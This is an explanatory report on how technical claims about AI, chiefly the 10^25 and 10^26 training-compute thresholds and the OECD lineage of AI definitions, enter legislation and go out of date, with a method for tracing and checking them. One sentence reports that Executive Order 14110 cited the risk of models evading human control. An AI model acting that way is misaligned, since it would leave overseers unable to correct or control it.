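# How outdated technical claims about AI survive in legislation and regulatory guidance

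## Technical claims in law and how they go out of date

The European Union's AI Act puts extra safety duties on the developer of any general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Lawmakers settled on that threshold in 2023. In December 2026 it still determines which models are initially subject to the extra duties, although developers now train and run their models quite differently.

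Laws on AI contain many such figures and phrases, and most rest on a technical claim, meaning a statement about how AI systems work or what they can do that a legal text makes or depends on. The claim behind 10^25 is roughly that more computation in training makes a model more capable, that the most capable models carry the gravest risks, and that those models lie above that threshold. A claim is outdated if it had reasonable support when lawmakers adopted it but later evidence contradicts or sharply narrows it.

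Mistakes in such claims became more expensive on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

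### Compute, weights and watermarks

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers over and over until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Lawmakers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (Engineers also use similar letters for operations per second, a speed. In these laws they mean a total.)

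A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The legal total can be higher because the Act's explanatory text, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune, or adapt, an existing model through further training.

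Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce answers, about two operations per parameter for each token. Developers can often get better answers by running the model longer on each question, which raises inference compute without changing the total training compute.

A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing its parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Wang and Barocas (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that someone can fine-tune such a model without knowing how it was built. The developer cannot recall the copies. "Open source" usually implies more, such as a permissive licence or access to the training code, but legal texts do not always distinguish the two terms.

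A watermark is a machine-detectable signal in generated text, images, audio or video. In text, it can be a slight statistical bias in word choice that a reader will not notice but a detector with the right key can measure. In an image, it can be tiny changes across many pixels. A watermark is robust to the extent that the detector can still find it after someone crops, compresses, translates or rewrites the content.

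### The kinds of text and who can change them

The same claim can sit in several texts at once, and a repair has to reach the right one. The EU's arrangement looks like this:

| Text | Who can change it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Binds |
| Recital (the numbered reasons at the head of a statute) | Parliament and Council, along with the statute | Does not bind on its own |
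| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binds |
| Guidance | The regulator that issued it | Steers conduct without being law |
| Code of practice | Its drafters, with the Commission's help | Voluntary; the Commission assesses whether it is adequate |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but a firm that follows it gets a presumption that it complies |

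Recitals have limited legal force, but courts and authorities read the articles in light of them (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), so an old technical claim in a recital can still affect how they interpret a newer article.

A text's legal rank does not reliably predict how fast it changes, even for statutes. The AI Act took three years from proposal to publication, but its first amendment took about eight months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* dates the Commission's proposal for the amendment to November 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 27 July 2026 as the day it took effect. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none between them, so the compute figure in Article 51 did not change.

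Technical standards, which ought to hold the details that change, have been slow to arrive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a code of practice instead, which gives them no presumption of compliance.

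Delegated acts let the Commission change "non-essential elements" of a law without reopening the whole law (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The Commission already has this power over the compute threshold, and Parliament and Council have three months, which they can extend, to object to a draft. The Commission has been slow to use it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief national governments in September on plans to update the threshold. It had still not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

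In the United States, an agency that wants to change a binding rule must normally publish a draft, take comments and then wait 30 days after publishing the final version. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article on rules whose measurements stop serving their purpose, lists the alternatives, which are non-binding guidance and an "interim final rule" that takes effect before the agency collects comments. The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule in October 2023, after Nvidia had redesigned its chips to fit just inside the previous year's export limits. The rule took effect within a week of its announcement, but this was still a year after the limits it corrected.

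### Four forms of technical claim

Technical claims in law are easiest to spot when they are numbers. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Anyone who relies on that figure accepts the factual claim that models with a broad range of skills are seldom trained with less compute.

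A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the thing it cares about. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows how this works. The article is about "high impact capabilities", which cannot be measured directly, so it presumes a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A checker should examine the number and the proxy separately, since either can fail without the other. American export controls on supercomputers failed in both ways. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that in 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers caught up, and officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more steps, 85,000 million in 2000. Raising the limit worked for a while, but by the late 1990s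 buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters faster than most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines could no longer restrict access to that much computing power. The controls stayed in force until 2006.

Other legal provisions assume that something is technically feasible. The AI Act requires the output of systems that generate synthetic content to be "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as artificial, as the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* summarises it. Since 2 December 2026 this requirement has covered systems that were on the market before August. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as technology allows, but the duty achieves little unless somebody can build a mark that survives ordinary handling. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could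 cause critical harm, and so assumed that such an assessment is possible.

The belief behind an exemption is the hardest to find, because the text may never state it. Providers of general-purpose models must document certain information about them "unless they qualify for the open-source exemption", according to a European Commission FAQ. The exemption makes sense if publishing a model reveals much of what the documents would have, or if open models are rarely the dangerous ones. A checker has to work out which belief the drafters held before asking whether it is true. An older American law, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, imposed royalties on digital recording equipment but left recordings on computer hard drives outside its definitions, because Congress expected households to copy music on digital tape. The Act was obsolete in under six years. When the record industry sued the maker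 of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device.

### Outdated claims and their lookalikes

People call a rule outdated for several reasons, which require different repairs. A claim is outdated if a careful expert would have accepted it when it was adopted but would reject it on today's evidence. Finding out what an expert would have accepted at the time takes some research.

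Some claims lacked support even when they were written into law. The bet on digital tape is probably one of these, since few households owned a recorder when Congress wrote the statute around it. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) found several such beliefs in national AI strategies, including that better AI requires more data, and argued that governments repeated them so often that they passed for established fact. It helps to ask what evidence the drafters could have cited at the time. If there was none, updating the figure will not help, because the new figure will be just as unsupported. Corrections can go out of date too. The paper's own counterpoint, that AI can imitate only narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks, has aged worse than some of the assumptions it criticized.

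Researchers still dispute some of the technical claims that laws rely on. Article 51 allows the Commission to classify models by "indicators and benchmarks", and SB 1047 also relied on pre-release testing. Wang and Barocas doubt that testing a model by itself reveals much about harm, since the people who adapt and use it shape what it does. Many of the researchers who build such tests think them informative, if imperfect. When people who know the current evidence still defend both answers, it is premature to call the claim either outdated or settled. A drafter can instead say openly that the rule rests on a judgement and set a date to review it.

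Finally, a deliberately rough rule can look like an outdated one. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. Legislators knowingly accepted those errors because drivers can obey, and police can enforce, a number far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who calls a rule overinclusive when it catches cases its purpose does not cover and underinclusive when it misses cases its purpose does cover. A few models on the wrong side of a compute threshold therefore do not show that the threshold is outdated. The recital behind Article 51 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and 10^25 as an "initial threshold".

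A rough threshold remains defensible, however, only if its drafters knew it would misclassify some cases and it still misclassifies about as many as they accepted. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the drafters meant the 10^25 threshold to "single out the most advanced models", which at that time came from a handful of companies. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. If so, a rough threshold may still be a sound choice, but 10^25 may no longer be the right figure.

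### What it takes for a consensus to move

Each of these questions depends on what experts accept, and experts do not settle such matters by vote. Saying that a consensus has changed means judging, from a body of work, that separate groups using different methods on current systems now reach the new conclusion, and that researchers who once defended the old one have mostly stopped relying on it. An explanation of why the earlier evidence pointed the other way also helps a great deal.

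One contrary paper rarely shows this much. Wang and Barocas describe how the same model can behave very differently depending on how its users prompt or fine-tune it, so a surprising result may be due to the set-up and not recur in another laboratory. How much a single result can prove also depends on the kind of claim. "Trained models hold no copies of their training data" is a universal claim, so one well-verified counterexample refutes it as worded, though it leaves open how common copies are. "Providers can mark their output so that detectors find it" needs only one workable method to be true. A paper that breaks one watermark doesn't refute it. That would take repeated failures across different designs, or a general argument covering them all. The claim that more training compute goes with more capability describes a tendency, so single exceptions barely weaken it.

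Claims about trends need a series of measurements to support them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites one for the cost of training a model to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy, which fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 as hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved. Such evidence makes it hard to deny that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but it does not show what the threshold should be now. By mid-2025 France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold to spare local firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed a revision together with a way for developers to contest their classification. Both groups agreed that the old figure needed changing, but this did not amount to agreement on a replacement.

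## How to trace a claim to its source and check whether it still holds

To judge whether experts still accept a technical claim, a checker first needs the claim in plain words and the evidence that originally supported it. Both can be hard to find, because drafters borrow wording from one another and seldom cite the research it came from. The search has seven steps:

1. State the claim as a sentence that could be false.
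2. Find its earliest research source.
3. List the documents between that source and the legal text, such as white papers, impact assessments, hearings and earlier bills.
4. Compare the wording at each stage and note which qualifiers drafters dropped or added.
5. Date the evidence, not the document that cites it.
6. Look for later results.
7. Give a verdict.

Legal definitions of AI are good practice material for the first four steps, because researchers have already mapped where they came from. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the Aspen Institute's technology programme Aspen Digital, sort them into four lineages, each descending from one text:

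| Ancestor | What its drafters wanted | What the definition turns on |
|---|---|---|
| US defence authorization act, 2018 | To coordinate and fund military AI | Five overlapping descriptions, several of which compare machines with people |
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Non-binding principles that many countries could share | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
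| Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 | To protect consumers from unfair automated decisions | The part a program plays in a decision |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, 2024 | Duties for developers of broadly capable models | The range of tasks a model can do |

Garcia and Tursman, two of the handbook's editors, write that drafters often reuse a definition unchanged or with small changes, even for laws with very different goals, and can see little of what earlier drafters assumed.

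### State the claim so that it could be false

A definition is neither true nor false, so the checker has to work out what its drafters believed and state it as a claim that could be false. In May 2019, for example, the OECD described an AI system as one that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The corresponding claim is that people set the objectives that an AI system pursues.

A claim should be stated precisely enough that some result would count against it. If no such result comes to mind, the claim needs to specify a particular kind of system, something measurable and a date. The kind of system matters because "AI" can be defined very broadly. The American defence act of 2018 counts as AI any set of techniques designed "to approximate a cognitive task". Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, points out that this could include basic statistical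 models and recommendation algorithms, and hardly any finding would hold for all of those. The date matters because the meaning of "AI" also changes over time. The OECD's *What is AI?* gives the example of software that reads printed text from images, which people once widely considered AI and mostly no longer do.

### Find the earliest source and the documents in between

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traced the terms "AI model" and "AI system" through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. Most of the official definitions led back to the OECD. The OECD's expert group had adapted its picture of an AI system from a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which an "agent" perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and acts.

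People often stop too soon, at the best-known document. The OECD recommendation reports no research, though it looks like an origin because so many governments cite it. There is an earlier source to find if the supposed source has references of its own, or if its distinctive phrases appear in an older document. Sometimes there is no reference to follow. Sun and colleagues found no explicit citation of the OECD in the legislative text of the EU AI Act, only acknowledgements in the recitals and supporting documents. In such cases, searching for an unusual phrase, such as "machine-based system", helps.

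This claim traces back to a textbook's description of agents, not to an experiment. The checker should record this, because it means no measurement supported the wording in the first place.

Aspen Digital's *A Brief Timeline of AI Definitions* (2026) is a useful model for the list of intermediate documents. It charts laws, bills, executive orders and guidance from 2018 to 2025, including texts that never became law. Failed bills belong on the list because drafters reuse them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act did not pass in 2019 or 2022, but U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) repeats the 2022 bill's definition of an "augmented critical decision process" word for word. Impact assessments and hearing transcripts also belong on the list because drafters often give their reasons only in these documents.

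Five official documents that make the same claim amount to only one source if their drafters copied one another. The usual signs are identical odd phrasing and dates showing that each body revised its text to match the other's. The OECD shaped its 2023 update partly to match the EU's draft law, and the EU's final text then moved towards the OECD's wording. Their agreement is evidence of good coordination, but not that the description is correct.

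### Compare the wording

Custis, Walker and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, set the OECD's wording beside that of its American descendants. With the texts that Sun and colleagues quote, the sequence runs as follows:

| Text | Wording on objectives | Wording on autonomy, within the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OECD expert group, 2019 | "a given set of Objectives" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
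| OECD recommendation, May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | "human-defined objectives" | None |
| OECD update, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "varying levels of autonomy", and possible "adaptiveness after deployment" |

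The expert group's version does not contain "human-defined". Somebody added the phrase between that version and the recommendation, and Congress copied it into the National AI Initiative Act. The OECD dropped it in 2023, but it remains in the Act, and Presidents Biden and Trump used the Act's definition in a total of six executive orders from 2023 to 2025. Congress itself also changed how the definition describes systems that turn what they perceive into models. The expert group wrote that they do this "manually or automatically", but the Act says only "in an automated manner". Read literally, that excludes a system whose model of the world was written by hand.

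Specialists make mistakes at this step too. Custis and colleagues list the EU AI Act among the laws that use the 2019 definition, while Sun and colleagues connect it to the updated one. The table shows that Sun and colleagues are right, because only the updated definition contains the Act's phrase "explicit or implicit".

Comparing only the wording of two definitions can also miss differences in how people interpret them. Both the updated OECD definition and Colorado's require that a system "infers" how to produce its output. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the handbook's entry on the OECD update, argues that rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA do not infer anything, so the definition excludes them, but that it covers an ordinary weather forecasting system. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the entry on Colorado, reads nearly the same sentence as covering rule-based systems.

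Each lineage has different unstated assumptions. In the defence lineage, the assumption is that an overly broad definition does no harm. Dalton explains that the 2018 definition helped the Pentagon coordinate its programmes and justify their budgets, and breadth was an advantage for those purposes. In a law that imposes duties, the same breadth could catch ordinary automation. Nathan Walker, who wrote the entry on the National AI Initiative Act, notes that a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still cites the 2018 version, which he considers an error. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Aspen Digital's Defining Technologies of Our Time* attributes the same mistake to several federal agencies.

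The OECD wrote that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", but this disclaimer was lost when EU lawmakers used terms from the same family, "AI model" and "AI system", to decide who owes which duties. Sun and colleagues also show that the meaning of "model" changed. In the textbook, a model is the part of an agent that predicts how the world will respond, and a different part decides what to do. The OECD merged the two in 2022, describing this as an effort to simplify. Today people call the whole neural network behind a chatbot a model, and it does much of the deciding. The boundary can matter in a dispute, as when the face-recognition company Clearview AI argued to regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of facial data.

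The limits on a definition can move into other definitions, as they did with automated decisions. *Lineage Entries*, by Winters, Cavello and Richardson, records that the 2019 bill covered processes that make or facilitate a decision "that impacts consumers". The sponsors dropped those three words in 2022 but put the limit back through companion terms such as "critical decision" and "covered entity". A drafter who borrows only the main definition gets the broad wording without its limits. A checker should therefore read the surrounding definitions before calling a qualifier lost.

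California's privacy rules changed more substantially. An early draft from the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions. The final rule of September 2025 covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business can stay outside the rule if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Unlike the draft, the final rule depends on the factual claim that a reviewer who meets these conditions really makes the decision and does not just approve the machine's output.

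Dropping a qualifier can improve a definition. Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", and adaptable to many tasks. (Self-supervision means learning to predict missing or upcoming pieces of the data, without human labels.) *Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, shows that the EU and the Biden administration kept the reference to self-supervision, while California left it out of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. California's definition will therefore survive a change in training methods. But it also requires that a model be "designed for generality of output", which is a new weak point because developers can argue about what they designed a model for.

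Some definitions need fewer updates than others. Garcia and Tursman note that ChatGPT's arrival in 2022 led to a push to change definitions based on capabilities, including the OECD's. The Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition needed no update because it describes what a program does in a decision and doesn't specify the technique.

### Date the evidence, not the document

A new report can rest on old tests, because researchers publish months after testing a model and government documents cite the paper later still. Checking whether a claim still holds requires the date of the test, which papers often leave out.

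In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the language models tested in published papers trail the best model available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept 18,574, all of which test a named language model on an applied task and report a number. A language model sorted the papers and extracted the data, and they coded a sample by hand to check its output. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model available on the test date minus the score of the best model the paper tested.

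The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated. For comparison, a major model generation is worth about 12 points. The gap widened by about 4 points a year.

These figures depend heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process stated when the tests took place. For the others, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a later test date widens the gap because the best model available by then was stronger. Assuming no delay between testing and publication raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and have a scored model, the median is 3.52.

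There are two plausible reasons for the difference between 10.45 and 3.52. Researchers may typically run their tests much earlier than 180 days before publication, in which case the main figure makes their choice of model look worse than it was. Or researchers who record their test dates may also tend to pick newer models. They are not a random sample, since 28% of the medical papers gave a date but only 5% of the coding papers did. Gringras and Salahshoor do not try to separate these explanations. The median paper trails the frontier under every assumption they tried, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A checker should therefore look for a paper's test date rather than mark the paper down by 10 points or by 3.5. If no date is given, it is better to treat it as a range from the model's release to the paper's publication.

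Both medians measure the gap on the day of the test, so they don't include how far the frontier moves before a legislator reads the paper. About 17% of the papers had a gap of zero, and even those can be well out of date by the time someone cites them.

The wording of abstracts makes this harder to notice. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested, and that share is growing. When a white paper cites "AI cannot do X", the original finding may be that one inexpensive model could not do it with its reasoning mode switched off. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models with such a mode disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether pessimistic papers used older models than other papers did, and found no clear difference.

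*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 publications from July 2025 to July 2026 and reports how old the newest model in each was when the publication appeared. The median age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. In 35 of the 40, at least one model family already had a successor. Only seven identified the exact version tested, and in three, some tests had clearly been rerun on a newer model.

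Iacono chose the 40 publications by hand, for variety, so the medians describe those publications and not the field. He had no fixed search procedure or second coder, and every publication he picked included an OpenAI model. His measure can err in either direction. He counted only the newest model in each paper, so the main experiment may have used an older one. For a label like "ChatGPT", he used the family's first release, although the provider may have updated the product since. Journal articles plausibly lag behind preprints because peer review takes time, but a seven-to-one ratio from 39 papers is too weak to rely on.

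Neither audit covers the further delay between a paper's publication and its citation in a policy document. A checker can measure that delay for a single claim from the list of documents. In the OECD lineage, Congress enacted the 2019 wording about 19 months after the OECD adopted it, and Colorado took up the 2023 update in about six months. In 2026 Walker was still urging Congress to adopt the update. These are delays in copying a phrase, and research findings may reach policy documents faster or slower.

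Delays in publishing research and making law add up. Suppose a journal article tests a model that is 395 days old when the article is published, an impact assessment cites the article a year later, and the law then takes three years from proposal to publication, as the EU AI Act did. The model is about five years old when the law is published.

### Look for later results

An old result may still be true, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, though they did not check whether newer models would have changed any paper's conclusion. Iacono similarly argues that a 500-day-old study can still be the authority on the system it examined, while a three-week-old benchmark result can mislead if nobody knows how the product was set up. The age of the evidence is therefore a reason to search for later results, but it doesn't settle whether the claim still holds.

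A single success refutes a claim that models cannot do something, so such a claim almost always warrants a new search for counterexamples. A demonstration that a model can do something usually stays valid for longer, although the provider may since have blocked the behaviour in its product.

The most likely mistake is to assume that the newest paper has the newest evidence. Iacono found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Another mistake is to compare scores from different test set-ups. On a benchmark of real software bugs, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, but the prompts and tools had changed as well as the model. If a claim matters and nobody has retested it, a regulator with technical staff can rerun a small set of well-chosen cases on a current model. Iacono recommends this to researchers and suggests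 including borderline cases and the most serious failures.

How urgently to search depends on the kind of claim. Iacono's term for what is at stake is claim currency, meaning how far a conclusion is still supported after models, tools and methods have changed. He distinguishes four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Examples | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, pass rates, what AI can or cannot do | Fast; one major release can overturn it |
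| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, use of tools, speed, cost | Fast; it can change whenever the provider changes the product |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Typical mistakes, effects of prompting, overconfidence | Varies; the pattern can outlast the score |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, changes in how people work | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

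Iacono offers this as a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it as a timetable for expiry. It does turn into a short checklist for legal texts:

- Which kind of claim is it? If a sentence combines two, such as what a model can do and how far people trust it, split it and check each part.
- Do the original researchers name the exact model, its settings and the test date? If not, the result cannot support a precise figure in a rule.
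- For a claim about capability or product behaviour, has a major successor or product change appeared since the test? If so, look for a retest before relying on the claim.
- For a claim about errors or about people, does the explanation depend on how capable the model was? If people trusted a system because it was usually right, a better model may change the finding.
- Would a moderate change in the result alter anyone's legal duties? If not, the search can wait.

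### Give a verdict

A claim may still hold, may be outdated, or may never have had support. Researchers may also dispute it, or the drafters may have knowingly chosen it as an approximation. People who check claims tend to call every failed claim "outdated", and the mistake becomes clear when the proposed correction doesn't fix the problem.

One example is the claim that people set the objectives an AI system pursues. Walker wants Congress to revise it because developers increasingly design AI agents to define their own intentions. Mitchell is unhappy with the OECD's replacement, "explicit or implicit objectives", because it leaves out people. A machine may work out for itself that it must fetch bread before making a sandwich, but a person still asked for the sandwich.

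Splitting the claim resolves much of this disagreement. People still set the overall goal of ordinary AI products, so that part holds as of December 2026. They do not set every intermediate objective, but they didn't in 2019 either, since planning programs had already been choosing their own sub-goals for decades. The claim about intermediate objectives is therefore unsupported rather than outdated, and waiting for new evidence about agents would not have improved it. Walker's proposed wording, "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", fits this verdict fairly well because it covers the steps a system chooses for itself and still includes the people who set it to work. The checker should record the date of the verdict and what would reopen it, in this case products that choose their own overall goals.

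## Where the training-compute thresholds came from and how they spread

The training-compute figure of 10^26 appears in a July 2023 research paper and in a US executive order from that October. By August 2026, three US states had written it into law. The European figure, 10^25, has a separate history. Both rest on the claim that more training compute brings more capability and more risk.

### The research case for counting compute

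The argument begins with scaling laws, measured relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. Researchers train models of different sizes and record each one's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting data it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, provided they also add parameters and data in the right proportions.

Lower loss makes a model dangerous only if it brings new abilities and some of those abilities are harmful. The link to compute weakens at each of these steps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its smaller versions could hardly add or multiply, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Heim and Koessler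 (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm".

Heim and Koessler still prefer training compute to the alternatives, mainly because a developer can calculate it before a training run starts. A cloud provider can check the figure afterwards. Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they can only be run on a finished model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out university laboratories and most small firms. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, after which other evidence would determine which precautions the developer must take. They were answering Sara Hooker, who in 2024 had questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk at all and warned that such thresholds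 could soon be obsolete.

The 10^26 threshold can be traced to an appendix of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed safety standards and possibly licences for models with dangerous capabilities. They needed a way to identify those models in advance, but admitted that "we do not have a definite recommendation". One option they listed was to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. They doubted that any broadly capable model had dangerous capabilities yet, so the figure could not have come from measuring the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

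The appendix uses the number again when it suggests that models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" might get a blanket exemption. This was meant to reassure small and academic developers, since a run of that size would cost about $100 million in compute. An exemption is harder to support than a trigger, because it implies that models below the figure are almost certainly not dangerous, while a trigger implies only that models above it might be.

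Anderljung and colleagues also described how the figure would fail. As algorithms improve, the same compute produces a more capable model, so models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. They also noted that someone could take an openly published model just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. They tentatively suggested light requirements on publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount.

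### The executive order and the European figure

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, put the first training-compute threshold into effect. It required developers to notify the government of models they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the weights, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order cited the risk that models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control.

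At the time, no model on the market had passed 10^26, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation. The drafters were aiming at the next generation of models. The first model known to pass the threshold was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. Companies may still have filed some reports because of the threshold, since the reporting duty also covered planned models.

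The order came out three months after *Frontier AI Regulation* and used the same number, so the paper or the discussions around it are the likely source, though a matching round number doesn't establish which. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the figure. That is a fair criticism of the exact number, which the drafters set by judgement, since nobody could have tested a model of that size. It would be too harsh as a criticism of the use of training compute as a proxy, which a decade of scaling results supported.

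The order left out the paper's "for example" and its falling threshold. But section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until the department defined them.

The EU's drafters, by contrast, set their threshold at 10^25 to cover the most advanced models that already existed. The American threshold was ten times higher. Compute for leading models was then growing four- to fivefold a year, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only 17 to 20 months. A developer at 10^25 in October 2023 would have reached 10^26 between March and June 2025, and Grok 3 was released slightly before that.

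The two thresholds also differ in legal effect. A model that passes 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than those. By allowing this, European lawmakers kept some of the researchers' doubt about the number. But they also attached heavier duties to it. Developers covered by the American order mostly had to provide information, whereas those above the European threshold must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their systems.

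The figures also count slightly different things. Estimates of training compute usually cover only pre-training, the long initial run that gives a model its general knowledge. The EU's recital also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler objected that the scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. They accepted that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The EU therefore counts a stage that greatly affects capability, but in 2024 the compute used in that stage was a poor measure of its effect.

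Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out in March 2024 what the two thresholds meant in money. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed and rented at $2 an hour:

- One chip performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million.
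- Adding half again for bugs and failed runs brings the total to about $104 million.

The same calculation for 10^25 gives $10.4 million. Clark wrote that few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent more than $10 million, so the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### From California to Congress

The threshold survived the order's revocation because California had already borrowed it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the version the legislature passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, bringing a separate set of duties, while a model fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative of the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September,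 partly because he thought a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold again. The wording suggests that the threshold came from the order, since both texts use the unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which the European text lacks. (Most training uses floating-point arithmetic, so the difference has had little effect so far.) SB 53 dropped the $100 million cost condition and reserved its strictest duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

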